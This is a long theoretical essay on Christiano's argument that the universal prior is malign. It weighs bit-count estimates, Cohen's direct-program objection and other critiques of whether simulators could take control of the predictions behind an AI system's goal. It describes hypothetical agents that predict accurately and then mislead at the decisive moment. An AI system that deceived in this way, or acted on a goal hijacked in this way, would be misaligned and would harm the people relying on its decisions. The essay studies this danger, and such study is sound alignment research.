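Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control the output by moving iron. This rule is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but agents who wanted to influence the prior would look for simpler rules of the same kind.

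If someone uses the prior to make decisions, the agents have a motive to control its predictions, because that gives them some control over the decisions. Their output first has to match the real data to gain weight, and they can then change it to whatever serves their aims, as with H once the record ends.

Xu argues that the change of plan doesn't make the program longer, because the program contains no instruction to predict correctly and then mislead. The agents decide for themselves to be accurate until the moment that matters, so the program needs only the bits that produce the agents and read their output.

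The argument doesn't require most civilisations to try to control the prior. If a civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of trying, this adds only about 10 bits to the length of the simulation hypothesis. Christiano chose that probability as a cautious estimate and thought such strategies considerably more likely.

### A convenient output channel

The argument so far implies that a simulation hypothesis is short, but it also has to be shorter than the physics hypothesis. Christiano gives three reasons to expect that it is. The most direct is that a simulator can choose where to put the data.

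A simulator can choose both where its data appears and what format it takes, whereas a person's location is an accident of history and their nerve signals didn't develop to be readable by a short rule. In a later exchange with a critic, Christiano imagined that our physics were the Game of Life. Data on a hard disk would then be a complicated arrangement of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need long instructions to decode it. With a great engineering effort, a civilisation could make a single cell take on the data's values step by step, so that the program would only need to output that cell.

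The same applies to time. A record begins an arbitrary number of seconds after the start of the universe, and specifying that number takes about 59 bits. A simulator can instead wait a number of steps that is easy to describe, such as 10^1000. Searching for a distinctive pattern saves no bits in locating a typical person, but a simulator can build a pattern that is unlikely to arise by chance and put the data right next to it.

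Copies also save bits, one for each doubling of the number of places that yield the right data. A simulator that wrote the same string in 2^50 places would save 50 bits over one that wrote it once, provided the reading rule worked equally well at all of them. Christiano's list of possible methods also includes unusually energetic physical events and patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter, which a program might find more easily than it would find a camera on Earth.

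### The anthropic update

Even with a convenient output channel, the simulator has to choose this person's data to write there. If it chose at random among all the data that could be read anywhere in our universe, specifying the right string would take as many bits as the address.

Most places in the universe are empty space, and nobody feeds data from empty space into a universal prior, so a simulator that wants to influence decisions can ignore that data. Suppose 2^336 places in our universe yield some string, but people feed only 2^40 strings into a universal prior. A simulator that divided its output equally among those 2^40 strings would give each one a share of 2^(−40), so selecting the right one would take 40 bits instead of 336. This saving is called the anthropic update. The name refers to reasoning from the fact that an observer exists, in this case someone who uses the prior.

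The choice of reference machine can shorten the simulation hypothesis further. A universe can have a short program on one machine and a much longer one on another. Agents know that they can only influence people whose reference machine gives the agents' universe a short program, so they can ignore everyone else. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine. The agents can therefore give each of these universes a million to a billion times as much of their output, which saves 20 to 30 bits.

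Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that the universal prior doesn't favour data that something inside a universe is trying to predict. He considers this a kind of mistake, since anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and thinks it lends Christiano's argument some credence. He still has many reservations about whether the argument works. One possible reply is that a short program could select such data directly, without any agents, and then nobody would be there to change it afterwards.

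### Strings on which decisions depend

The simulator can narrow its choice further by writing only strings that affect important decisions. As an illustration, Xu suggests that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough, which would save another 10 bits. Christiano, in a discussion of his argument, used the example of one string in a quadrillion, which would save about 50 bits.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case close to the definition of H. People use the universal prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will output after thinking for a year. They can then act on the prediction without waiting, so anyone who controls it can influence what they do.

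H would be an even more attractive target, because H's output defines the goal of a powerful AI system. Selecting one of 8.2 billion living people takes 33 bits if each gets an equal share of the simulator's output. If the simulator instead gave half its output to the person in the definition, selecting them would take only 1 bit. So using a person's data in such a definition could itself make the simulation hypothesis shorter.

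### The ledger

Five quantities determine which hypothesis is shorter:

- P is the number of bits for the laws and initial conditions of our universe.
- P' is the same for the simulator's universe.
- L is the number of bits for the location and the reading rule.
- c is the number of bits for the output channel, including the format of the data in it.
- s is the selection cost, which is −log₂ of the share of the simulator's output that consists of this person's data. (It has nothing to do with the stimuli in the record.)

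A physics hypothesis takes P + L bits and a simulation hypothesis takes P' + c + s. The simulation hypothesis is therefore shorter if

P' + c + s < P + L.

The convenient output channel makes c small, and the anthropic update and the attention to important decisions make s small. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries to influence the prior, that adds 10 bits to s.

H also has to respond to new stimuli, so each program needs instructions for putting them into its universe. These instructions count towards L in a physics hypothesis, where they change what the simulated person sees, and towards c in a simulation hypothesis, where they put the stimuli somewhere the simulator will find them.

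The ledger omits the bits for quantum outcomes and for noise in the record, on the seemingly reasonable assumption that both hypotheses need the same number. A program with a simulator in our future still has to specify the branch in which this person lived. A simulator in another universe has to guess the outcomes, and each wrong guess uses output that could have gone to the right data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two universes take the same number of bits, so P = P', and that L = 400, c = 60 and s = 40.

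| Part of the program | Physics hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and initial conditions | P | P |
| Location and reading rule | 400 | – |
| Output channel | – | 60 |
| Selection cost | – | 40 |
| Total | P + 400 | P + 100 |

The simulation hypothesis is 300 bits shorter, which favours it by about 2 × 10^90 to 1. This difference already includes 40 bits for selecting this person, because the simulator gives them only one part in 2^40 of its output, or about one part in a trillion. If only one civilisation in a million tried to influence the prior, the difference would fall by 20 bits to 280. The two hypotheses would be equally long only if selecting this person took 340 bits instead of 40.

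L = 400 is probably too low, because a 336-bit address would leave only 64 bits for the reading rule. But the example also assumes that selection takes only 40 bits, which matters most when the simulator lives in another universe.

### Simulators in another universe

A simulator in another universe might have a large advantage in P'. Hutter conjectured that the laws of our universe take about 16,000 bits, whereas Xu estimated that a universe with agents takes 128 bits, including the output channel. With L = 400, the physics hypothesis takes about 16,400 bits, and the simulation hypothesis takes 128 bits plus the bits needed for selection.

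However, the simulator has to find our universe among all the others before it can find the person. If each string's share of the simulator's output equaled its weight under the physics hypothesis, this person's data would get a share of 2^(−16,400). Selection would then take 16,400 bits, and the total would be 16,528 bits, which is 128 more than the physics hypothesis needs. Simple laws in the simulator's universe don't shorten the total on their own, because s still includes the bits for our own laws.

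The anthropic update and the attention to important decisions have to make up the difference. If together they save a bits, then s = P + L − a, and the condition for a shorter simulation hypothesis becomes

P' + c < a.

Xu guesses that the reference machine saves 20 to 30 bits and importance saves 10, for a total of 30 to 40 of the 128 bits needed. The simulator would have to save the other 88 to 98 bits by ignoring strings that nobody feeds into any universal prior. There may be more than enough such strings, since most programs contain no observers.

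Xu also guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using the prior, with a particular reference machine, for an important decision. That is 8 million bits, but they can't all count as a saving, because if the physics hypothesis takes 16,400 bits, no method of selecting its output can save more than that. The megabyte seems to describe the observations that contain these facts, and a short program can print a long series of observations.

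Christiano prefers to estimate s directly, as the logarithm of the number of predictions that simulators want to influence. If there were 2^40 of these and each got an equal share, s would be 40 bits and the simulation hypothesis would take 168 bits, 16,232 fewer than the physics hypothesis. But 2^40 is a small number for all the important predictions in all the universes that a simulator might consider. Nobody has a good estimate of the number. Different assumptions about it can make the simulation hypothesis anywhere from about a hundred bits longer than the physics hypothesis to thousands of bits shorter.

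### Simulators later in our own universe

The simulator could also live in our own universe, long after the person's death. P' then equals P, so the simulation hypothesis is shorter if c + s is less than L.

Such a simulator wouldn't have to search through other universes and might instead copy the record from an archive. Selecting one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived takes about 37 bits, and fewer if the simulator is mainly interested in people whose data define something important. With L = 400, the simulation hypothesis would then be shorter as long as the output channel took no more than 362 bits. A civilisation with millions of years to prepare might find a place that takes far fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary spot on Earth, although it would first have to exist and want to do this.

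Christiano concedes that the person's own location has the advantage of being earlier in the history of the universe, when there was less for a program to search through. A later civilisation has to make its message stand out from everything built since. He expects this to matter little compared with the advantage of choosing the output channel on purpose.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument, which can be made more generally. That may be true for arguments about what an AI system should believe, but Christiano's definition of H explicitly depends on the prior, so the bit count can't be left out here.

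### Simulators that supply only the data

A simulator in either universe could also produce the person's data without simulating the surrounding world, or even the person. It might copy the record from an archive, or compute only the responses that the record contains. The universal prior weights a program only by its length and output, so it doesn't matter whether the string came from a complete world or a list of numbers. Leaving out the world saves the simulator computing power but doesn't shorten the program.

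What H is depends on the hypothesis. In a physics hypothesis, H is a human being who thinks about the questions at the terminal. A simulator that runs a complete world may also simulate a human being, even if it later changes what that person sees or says. If the simulator supplies only data, there may be no human at the terminal, only responses chosen to serve the simulator's aims. In that case, the expectation that H would give a low number to a world full of torture would fail, because it relied on H being a person.

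### Adding the weights of many simulators

Simulation hypotheses can together outweigh the physics hypothesis even if each one is longer, because the weights of all the programs that print the record add up. If each were 20 bits longer, 2^20 of them would equal the physics hypothesis in weight, and 2^30 would outweigh it by 1,024 to 1.

Additional simulators add weight to the simulation hypothesis only if separate programs read their messages. Two simulators who cooperate on the same message at the same place add no weight, because one program reads both. If they write at two different places, each with its own 60-bit description, they double the weight, which shortens the effective description by one bit. There are only 2^60 strings of 60 bits, so the doubling can't continue indefinitely. The weights of separate programs for physics hypotheses add up in the same way.

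Simulators with different aims would all write the same record but disagree about what comes after it. If a hundred of them had equal weight, each would determine about 1 percent of H's response, and their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests they could avoid this if each acted with a probability of 1 percent, so that usually only one or a few tried to influence any decision. Each would lose about 6.6 bits by holding back, which in the worked example would reduce its lead over the physics hypothesis from 300 bits to about 293.

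## Whether the simulator really saves bits

A simulation hypothesis is shorter only if the simulator can single out a person with fewer bits than an address takes. With L = 400 bits for the location and the reading rule, c = 60 for the output channel and s = 40 for selection, the simulation hypothesis was 300 bits shorter. But the 40 was invented, and the simulator also has to find this person among all the others. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a program that runs a simpler universe and must still "specify the human in their simulation". The simulator saves no bits if specifying the human takes as many as the address does.

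Christiano answered a very general form of this objection. A reader had argued that a manipulative program must predict our world correctly before it can mislead anyone, so it must contain everything an honest program contains plus the manipulation, and can never be shorter. Christiano replied that a short program can run a long one as a subroutine. By the reader's logic, the shortest program that simulates the universe would have to be longer than the shortest one that simulates only the Earth in 1997, because the universe includes it. The reader went back to the original argument and no longer saw an obvious hole in it. A simulation hypothesis can therefore be shorter in principle, but whether it is depends on how large s is.

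### Selection in place of location

A simulator can divide its output among people in two ways. It may write different people's data in different places, and the program then has to specify which place to read. Or it may pick one person at random, using random bits that ultimately come from the program. Either way, if one person's share of the output is one part in 2^40, locating that person adds 40 bits to the program's length.

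If the simulators pick data at its natural frequency, giving each string the same share of their output as it has among physics hypotheses, they save no bits. For a simulator in our own universe, s then equals L, and the simulation hypothesis is c bits longer than the physics hypothesis, whoever the person is. With c = 60, the odds are about 10^18 to 1 in favour of the physics hypothesis. Christiano accepts this, and wrote that simulators who ran programs at random would predict as well as the universal prior does but would control only a small part of its predictions.

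Suppose the simulators ignore empty space and give equal shares to the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Then s is about 37 bits. A physics hypothesis also needs about 37 bits to specify one person, so these bits cancel. The other 363 bits of L distinguish people from empty space, and the relevant signals from everything else that happens in a body. The simulation hypothesis has the 60 bits of c instead.

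One commentator on a related question doubted that the number of bits needed to specify an observer grows with the logarithm of the number of observers, since the universe contains no phone book in which to look them up. Someone else replied that a rule able to point to any of N places needs at least about log₂ N bits to pick one, even if real programs need more. The phone book does matter, though, because a simulator with an archive of everyone who has ever lived has one that a program starting from particles and fields lacks.

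Simulators who want to influence decisions have no reason to treat people equally. If the data of 1,000 people define something important, and the simulators divide their output equally among those people, s is only 10 bits. Everybody else gets no output. For an ordinary person whose data nobody uses, these simulators add nothing to the weight of simulation hypotheses, and a physics hypothesis could easily dominate. The argument is therefore much stronger for a definition that somebody intends to use than for one written down as an exercise.

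All these cases follow from the condition that simulators must save more than c bits by ignoring data that don't interest them. Christiano stated the same condition in terms of fractions. Simulators control only a fraction of the prior's weight, but they gain by restricting themselves to interesting worlds and places, and he thought the gain was probably much larger than the loss. With c = 60, the data that interest them must make up less than 2^(−60) of the weight of physics hypotheses.

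A rough count suggests that the simulator does save bits. A hundred billion lives of eighty years each contain about 2^68 seconds of human life. A grid of 10-centimetre cells and one-second steps has about 2^336 combinations of place and time, so people take up roughly 2^(−268) of it. But this count gives all places equal weight, unlike the universal prior. If some short description leads directly to places with technology, people have a much larger share of the weight than 2^(−268), and the simulator saves correspondingly fewer bits.

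Christiano also relied on a fact about averages. Across all the strings that people feed into the prior for important decisions, the average number of bits is lowest when the output is divided according to how often each string occurs, with more important uses counting for more. Simulators who knew these frequencies would therefore do at least as well on average as any competitor, apart from the bits needed for the channel. They could still do worse for a particular person whom they consider an unlikely target.

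### Quantum outcomes on both sides

A physics hypothesis has to specify every quantum outcome that affects the person's data, which may take far more bits than the address. The simulator mostly can't avoid these bits either. If it could, its description would easily be the shorter of the two.

*Born rule or universal prior?*, which discusses how the prior treats quantum coin flips, considers a string of n random bits followed by whatever some hypothesis predicts. The string's description length is n, plus the length of the hypothesis, plus a term that grows with log n, which the discussion attributes to the need to specify how long the random part is. For a million coin flips, that last term would be around 20 bits, while the flips themselves would take a million bits under any hypothesis.

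A program with a simulator in our own future still has to specify the person's branch, and a simulator in another universe has to guess the random outcomes that determine that branch. If it spreads its output over all the possibilities, each sequence of n fair coin flips gets a 2^(−n) share, which adds n bits to the description. So with either kind of simulator, the outcomes add as many bits as they do under the physics hypothesis.

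The cancellation isn't exact, because a later simulator requires history to continue until a civilisation builds the output channel. If that happens in one in a thousand of the branches that follow the record, the simulation hypothesis takes 10 more bits. The physics hypothesis doesn't need those bits, because it only requires history to reach the person.

A simulator in another universe can save bits by ignoring every branch that contains no one who uses a universal prior. If only one branch in 2^50 contains such people, the simulator saves the 50 bits that a physics hypothesis needs to specify one of those branches. But it first has to find out which random outcomes lead to these people. One critic compared this to the halting problem, determining whether a program will ever stop, which no general method can solve. In many cases, the simulator may have to run the whole history to find out.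 Christiano said that his argument ignored the simulators' computational limits. These limits don't lengthen the program, but because of them a real simulator may save fewer bits than an ideal one.

### Camera bits

Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* argues that programs with manipulative agents don't form the bulk of the universal prior. Much of the response concerns what agents inside a program can know about its output. In the discussion that followed, Cohen raised a separate objection to the bit count, using Christiano's example of a camera on Earth.

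The agents write a mixture of many strings, and only the part of the mixture that matches this particular camera has any effect on its predictions. So the agents have to specify the camera too. In Cohen's view they pay the same cost as the intended program, minus whatever the anthropic update saves them by excluding data that nobody feeds into a universal prior. He then pointed out that a program could make the same update without any agents. It would contain a rule that picks out important data, and would sample from the data that satisfy the rule. The comparison is then between two totals:

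- for the agents, the bits needed to control the output successfully, plus the bits to specify the camera, minus the bits the anthropic update saves
- for the program with the rule, the bits to encode the update, plus the bits to specify the camera, minus the bits the update saves.

The bits to specify the camera appear in both totals, so Cohen crossed them off.

This adds a third candidate to the comparison, a direct program whose rule for finding important data takes e bits. If the rule narrows the field as far as the simulators do, both need the same s additional bits. Within one universe, the direct program then takes P + e + s bits and the simulation hypothesis takes P + c + s. The s cancels, so the direct program is shorter only if e is smaller than c.

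A direct program is a physics hypothesis with a better way of stating the location. It reads the actual person's data and contains nobody who might later change that data. So if Cohen is right that the rule is short, Christiano's definition of a person could succeed even though an ordinary address takes hundreds of bits.

Cohen had expressed the number of bits needed for selection as the difference between two enormous numbers, the bits to specify the camera and the bits the update saves. Christiano replied that the camera bits are the wrong quantity to start from, and that it is easier to estimate the difference directly as the logarithm of the number of predictions that the agents want to influence, which is rather small. In his account, the agents look at a simulated Earth, find the people whose predictions matter and copy their data. The number of bits a program would need to read those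 data off a particular hard drive is almost irrelevant to that task.

Christiano considers reading the hard drive closely comparable to reading the channel that a civilisation has prepared for the purpose, though he thinks reading the channel is far easier. On his accounting, the bits for the hard drive should be compared with c, and only the number of targets belongs in s.

Both accountings are arithmetically correct, since selection takes 40 bits whether one calculates it as 400 minus 360 or as the logarithm of a trillion. Christiano's way, taking the logarithm directly, gives a better estimate because a ten percent error in the figure of 400 would be as large as the result. But his point about the hard drive is strongest against a physics hypothesis that uses a plain address. Cohen's direct program avoids most of the address, so it needs a separate answer.

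Cohen also warned against making s too small. Agents who tried to influence only one string would need almost no bits to select it, but it probably wouldn't be the string in question. If they choose so few targets that the logarithm of the number is 7 bits below the number of bits truly needed for selection, there is a 99 percent chance that they miss any given camera. If different groups of agents choose different targets, about 1 percent of the groups will choose this one, but specifying one of those groups takes the 7 bits that were saved. A simulator can therefore lower s only if it has a reason to prefer this target to others. It might well have such a reason if the target is the person in the definition of an AI system's goal, but not if it is one camera among millions.

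Christiano largely agreed, and argued that agents could sample from the important predictions, just as a direct program would. He concluded that if a channel the agents control has more weight than the rule "sample an important prediction", they control all the important predictions. If the channel has less weight, they control only a tiny fraction of them, unless the two weights are very close.

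### Estimates for a direct program

To make the disagreement concrete, Cohen estimated how many bits each step would take. He also gave a range for each estimate, and was 50 percent confident that the estimate would still be in that range after another hour of thought.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
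| The agents guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to write strings that matter to someone | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead at the critical moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | – |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

The total is the sum of the five estimates. It leaves out the bits needed to select this camera from the important data, which are the same for both programs. On these figures the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are about 7 × 10^19 to 1. The ranges overlap a good deal, and Cohen said that errors in the different steps were likely to go in the same direction.

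Christiano made two objections. The first was that allowing 20 bits for the two decisions together means only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The second was that the comparison gave the direct program an unfair advantage, because it may search many possible worlds for important data, whereas the agents have to emerge in one world and guess its output channel. A simulation hypothesis could also search many worlds, looking for some pattern that agents could build in order to be found. Such a search would replace the first three steps. It would also make much of the fourth unnecessary if the pattern hardly ever occurs except where someone has deliberately built it.

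The question is then whether data that matter to someone's decision are easier to specify than the simplest pattern an engineer could produce. Christiano's candidates for the pattern include the sequence that occurs most often in a world and the record of its highest-energy experiments. A rule for picking out either one doesn't need the concepts of a decision or a universal prior. He found it hard to imagine a rule for important data without an obviously simpler counterpart of this kind.

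Cohen conceded that the search would save a significant number of bits. He also lowered his estimate for guessing the channel from 40 bits to 25, after Christiano asked what the step was supposed to cover. But he thought the program would also have to interpret a physical structure as a string of bits and, if agents put up several beacons, combine them or decide which one takes precedence. He also noted that a narrower category can be easier to specify than a broader one. "Prime numbers" probably takes fewer bits than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime has fewer than six factors. His very preliminary guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

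A difference of 8 bits means odds of 256 to 1, and 15 bits means about 33,000 to 1. These are large odds for anyone using the prior. But both men were judging the length of programs that nobody has written, and the uncertainty in any of the estimates is much larger than the difference in bits.

### The cost of specifying importance

The direct program needs a rule for importance, and Christiano had argued with another critic about the length of such a rule. The critic began with a version of the cancellation argument. An agent that wants to deceive people about a string must have that string as its target, which takes as many bits to specify as the string does. Specifying the agency takes more bits, so the total must be longer. Christiano replied that the intended program also has to specify a universe that can support life, so the agents add few bits, and that agents who consider only important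 strings need fewer bits for the target.

The critic then built a counterargument from this reply. If predicting a string is useful far out of proportion to the string's simplicity, there must be some reason. Describing that reason should itself be a short way to specify the string, without any agent. Such a description is another form of Cohen's direct program.

Christiano asked how many bits it would take to specify the property that people's predictions of a string, made with the universal prior, are very important. The program can't spell out which universal prior they use, because choosing one of the many possible reference machines would take enough bits to lose the comparison. It would have to refer to the prior indirectly, as whichever one the people in that world use. He thought this was unlikely to take fewer bits than specifying an arbitrary feature of a rich universe that living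 things can control, even after adding to the latter the bits lost because agents choose to control only some of those features. He admitted that it might, and that the entire dispute depended on such constants.

Finally, the critic argued that only the products of simple processes are important to predict, because complicated processes are rare and knowledge of them is rarely useful. Christiano replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. I find no good answer to this in the critic's position, and Christiano's point applies equally to people.

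 The person whose data define an AI system's goal needn't be any easier to locate than their neighbour.

Cohen estimates that a rule for finding important data takes 30 bits, which is fewer than four characters of text. That is hard to believe, because the rule has to pick out decisions from a world of particles and fields.

Under Christiano's definition of a person, unlike in the camera case, both sides can use the recorded stimuli to find their target. A program can search for the stimuli without a rule for importance. A simulator that receives the same stimuli could look them up in its archive, which would reduce the bits needed for selection to almost nothing. The comparison would then be between the bits needed to recognise the stimuli as physical events and the bits needed to deliver them to the simulator through a prepared channel.

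### Channels that simulators can't reach

Even if selection takes few bits, c may be large. Another critic, who described the arguments as weak, suspected that in most simple universes the inhabitants can't affect the most natural output channel. In a grid of cells, the simplest rule might read the first live cell from the first step onwards, long before life could develop. In our universe, the most natural location is probably one that nothing we do now can affect.

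Christiano answered that the same difficulty applies to the intended program, because a rule that starts reading at the beginning of time doesn't read a camera either. The comparison depends on whether the simplest channel that simulators can control is simpler than the camera, and he couldn't see how the camera could be simpler.

The critic agreed that the difficulty was shared, but thought this left a gap in the argument. Specifying the input channel, where the camera's data enter, accounts for nearly all the complexity of the intended program, so simulators would gain little if they faced similar complexity. Christiano answered that simulators can choose the least awkward channel, benefit from the anthropic update, and concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define importance. He added that the real competitor was probably a program that finds important strings,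 and that it would have to do so in very few bits.

The critic's point depends heavily on s. With L = 400 and s = 40, the simulation hypothesis is shorter as long as c is below 360, so the simulator's channel could take nearly as many bits to specify as the person's location. If s were 300, c would have to be below 100.

The critic also doubted that simulators could keep up with a channel. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, but it probably can't make one chosen cell display an arbitrary string at one bit per step. For a similar reason, a copy of the video game Minecraft built inside Minecraft can't run as fast as the original. A program can avoid this problem by reading the cell at long intervals that take few bits to specify.

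The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. Simulators might prefer to use their resources for other things. Christiano thought the total would be modest, since they could compute a string once and send it through many channels. But he conceded that an exact simulation of history might require a great deal of computation and predict some data much better than a less demanding one. In that case, he wrote, the prior might be harmless once one conditions on real data. He also thought the largest universes might have inhabitants with enough resources to run such a simulation.

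This concession matters for a detailed record of a person. If a simulator in another universe lacks the resources to simulate the exact history, it leaves some of the record unpredicted, and 300 additional unpredicted bits would cancel a 300-bit advantage. A simulator in our own future that copies the record from an archive doesn't have this problem.

### Leuenberger's simulated room

*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) applies the universal prior to an original and a copy, and its count favours the original. In the paper's thought experiment, a philosopher who needs money agrees to a brain scan. A scientist uses the scan to simulate the philosopher's brain, body and room so accurately that the two versions can talk by video without either knowing which is real. Each room has two doors. The original gets the money by leaving through the red door and nothing by leaving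 through the blue one. For the copy, the red door leads to a torturous death and the blue door to a painless end.

To decide which version the philosopher is likely to be, Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that output the structure of the philosopher's conscious experience. Such a program has four parts:

1. It computes the history of the universe.
2. It finds the mind in that history.
3. It translates the physical events there into a description of the computations that the mind performs.
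4. It derives the structure of the experience from those computations.

The first part is the same for both versions, because they live in the same universe, and the last is almost the same, because their minds work alike. For the second part, Leuenberger expects the number of bits needed to select the right mind to grow only with the logarithm of the number of minds, so he treats the difference as small. The result therefore depends mainly on the third part. In a brain, the movements of electric charge are already close to a description of what the neurons do. In the computer, the program has to interpret binary currents as numbers, and those numbers as the positions, shapes and activity of model neurons. He concludes that the program for the copy is longer.

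Even a difference of 20 bits would give odds of about a million to one. Leuenberger thinks the real difference is much larger, because software is usually far more complex than 20 bits, so the philosopher leaves through the red door. This step is doubtful because the program doesn't have to contain the scientist's software, which the simulated universe already produces. It only needs instructions for decoding the result, and Leuenberger doesn't estimate their length.

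The conclusion also depends on four assumptions. Rules much simpler than a mind must be enough to compute all of physical history. The mind must be in a universe far larger and older than itself. Many physical events must underlie its functioning, and the structure of experience must follow from how the mind functions. Leuenberger further assumes that mathematics can represent this structure.

Leuenberger's result doesn't contradict Christiano's, because the scientist didn't build the simulation to be easy to read. A simulator who wants to influence the prior writes the person's data in a prepared format, which makes most of the third part unnecessary. Leuenberger also allows that a mind on brain-like hardware or a quantum computer could take fewer bits to locate than a biological one. If his reasoning is right, simulations that people run for other purposes add little to the weight of simulation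 hypotheses, and the argument depends on simulators who deliberately build an output channel.

### The break-even point

If L = 400, c = 60 and the simulator is in our own universe, the two hypotheses are equally long when s = 340. The table shows the effect of dividing the simulators' output in different ways. All the figures are illustrative.

| How simulators divide their output | s | c + s | Shorter hypothesis |
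|---|---|---|---|
| At natural frequency | 400 | 460 | Physics, by 60 bits |
| Break-even | 340 | 400 | Neither |
| Equally among all who have ever lived, if one civilisation in a million tries | 57 | 117 | Simulation, by 283 bits |
| Equally among all who have ever lived | 37 | 97 | Simulation, by 303 bits |
| Equally among 1,000 people whose data define something important | 10 | 70 | Simulation, by 330 bits |

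As s rises from 330 to 350, the odds go from about a thousand to one for the simulation hypothesis to about a thousand to one against it. Outside this narrow range, one hypothesis has almost all the weight. If the simulators are interested in people, s stays well below 340, even if they have no special interest in this person.

The result is more sensitive to L. If simulators divide their output equally among everyone who has ever lived, c + s is 97 bits, so the physics hypothesis is shorter for anyone whose location and reading rule together take fewer than 97 bits. An ordinary location takes far more. A person who lives beside an object with a very short description might need fewer, but only if the reading rule is also short.

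A direct program includes the same s as the simulation hypothesis, so it is shorter whenever its rule for finding and reading important data takes fewer than 60 bits, or less than eight characters of text. That seems too short for such a rule. But c = 60 is also an invented number, and if the best channel a civilisation could build took 200 bits, the direct program would be shorter with any rule under 25 characters.

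## Whether beings inside a program could aim at the prior

Simulators save bits by ignoring most strings, so they must know roughly which ones someone will feed into a universal prior. If they can't find this out, they have to spread their output more widely, and s rises towards the break-even point of 340 bits.

### A prior that no program can run

No algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly, which Neth (2022) lists in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* as one of the prior's two well-known problems. Christiano describes simulators who search other universes for people who use the universal prior. One critic objects that these simulators live inside a program, so they can only do what a program can do. They can't simulate a universe where someone computes the prior exactly, so they can't search it. In any universe they can simulate, people must be using something else, perhaps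 an approximation.

The simulators affect the real prior, because they live inside one of the programs it weighs. But the people they want to influence use an approximation of it, and nobody has shown that changes in the prior carry over to the approximation. Anyone who needs an answer in finite time has to stop slow programs early, and a program that develops a whole civilisation before it prints anything is very slow.

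The critic also saw a timing problem. Suppose the simulators find someone whose approximation includes the simulators' own program. They are then simulating a universe that simulates them. The inner copy always runs more slowly than the original because the computer also has to work through irrelevant galaxies and other programs. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the program reads their output, that moment is far in their own past. They might guess that the program will keep reading from the same place, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast the user's world far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

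### Reasoning without a full simulation

Defenders of the argument replied that simulators only need to reason about the prior approximately. One compared them to one of ten experts advising a government. That expert can guess which signals make officials trust an adviser, and where the other nine are weak, without setting up a second government with ten cloned advisers. Another defender described a geometry contest in which each participant receives different facts about the same pyramid and has to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry can work out which of the others have enough facts, without knowing how they think.

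Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, called this kind of reasoning "metacosmology", meaning estimating which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want. Nobody could predict events in any one of these universes in detail, but it might be possible to estimate some statistics about all of them. Kosoy thinks the danger doesn't depend on unlimited computation and threatens any sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

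The critic accepted that idealised models are often useful but doubted that this one was. In some physical problems, a very small effect changes the whole result. The layer of air next to an aeroplane wing is thin, but a model that omits it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. An approximate prior contains simulated people who use a coarser approximation, which contains people who use a coarser one still, and the errors might grow at each level. The defender with the ten experts thought the errors probably wouldn't grow, but wasn't very confident. Chess programs can play well even if they treat the opponent's distant replies as random moves.

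A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where any definite answer would make itself false. Another participant in the discussion worried that simulators could send only noise through such an oracle. If they see a prediction of their own action and do the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. The defender replied that this depends on the case. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the prediction, the message can still carry 99 bits. The sceptic conceded the point and said that the question needs a proper mathematical model, which neither of them had.

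### What approximate reasoning concedes

Christiano's definition of a person avoids much of the objection. Nobody has to run the prior to use the definition, so a computable universe can contain someone who uses it. Simulators in another universe could discover that person by simulating our universe, and simulators in our own future could read about them in an archive. Both would find the record, which is the string they need to match.

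However, the reply concedes that whoever uses the definition also reasons about it only approximately. Simulators can change what an AI system does only if the system works out that they exist and roughly what they would write. A less capable system might reason only that H is a person and that people abhor torture, and would then act on that conclusion even if the definition referred to a simulator's output. One commentator noted that the better the AI system reasons, the more control the simulators have.

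The simulators therefore need a user who understands their plans and still relies on the definition. A person who understood the plans could stop using it, but an AI system that has U as its goal has no such reason to stop, because learning that simulators determine U doesn't change the goal.

### Guessing where the program reads

Simulators also need to know how the program reads its output, and Cohen argued that they can't learn this. They can study the physics of their universe, but the output never affects anything they observe. In his example, they live on the work tapes of a Turing machine with 80 output instructions. Each instruction writes 0, 1 or nothing to a tape they never see. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, so specifying one takes about 127 bits, and the simulators have no reason to prefer any of them. Swapping 0 and 1 in any rule gives an equally probable rule, so an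 attempt to output a 1 is just as likely to output a 0.

Christiano replied that the simulators want to output a whole string: the existing data followed by the bit they prefer. A rule that swaps the digits would get the existing data wrong and lose its weight, so it couldn't deliver the opposite message. The simulators can also ignore every rule they can't control. He supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of output rules read a given camera and a fraction 2^(−600) read the most energetic events in the universe. Simulators who controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage over the camera, even though they would almost certainly be wrong about any particular program.

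Cohen granted that writing a string somewhere makes the program slightly more likely to output it, but he considered this control extremely limited and imprecise. The earlier example allows for much imprecision. If the simulators had to hit one particular rule out of Cohen's 3^80, c would be 127 bits and the simulation hypothesis would take 167 bits in addition to the laws, compared with 400 for the physics hypothesis. The real value of c could be much larger, since 80 instructions describe only a toy machine.

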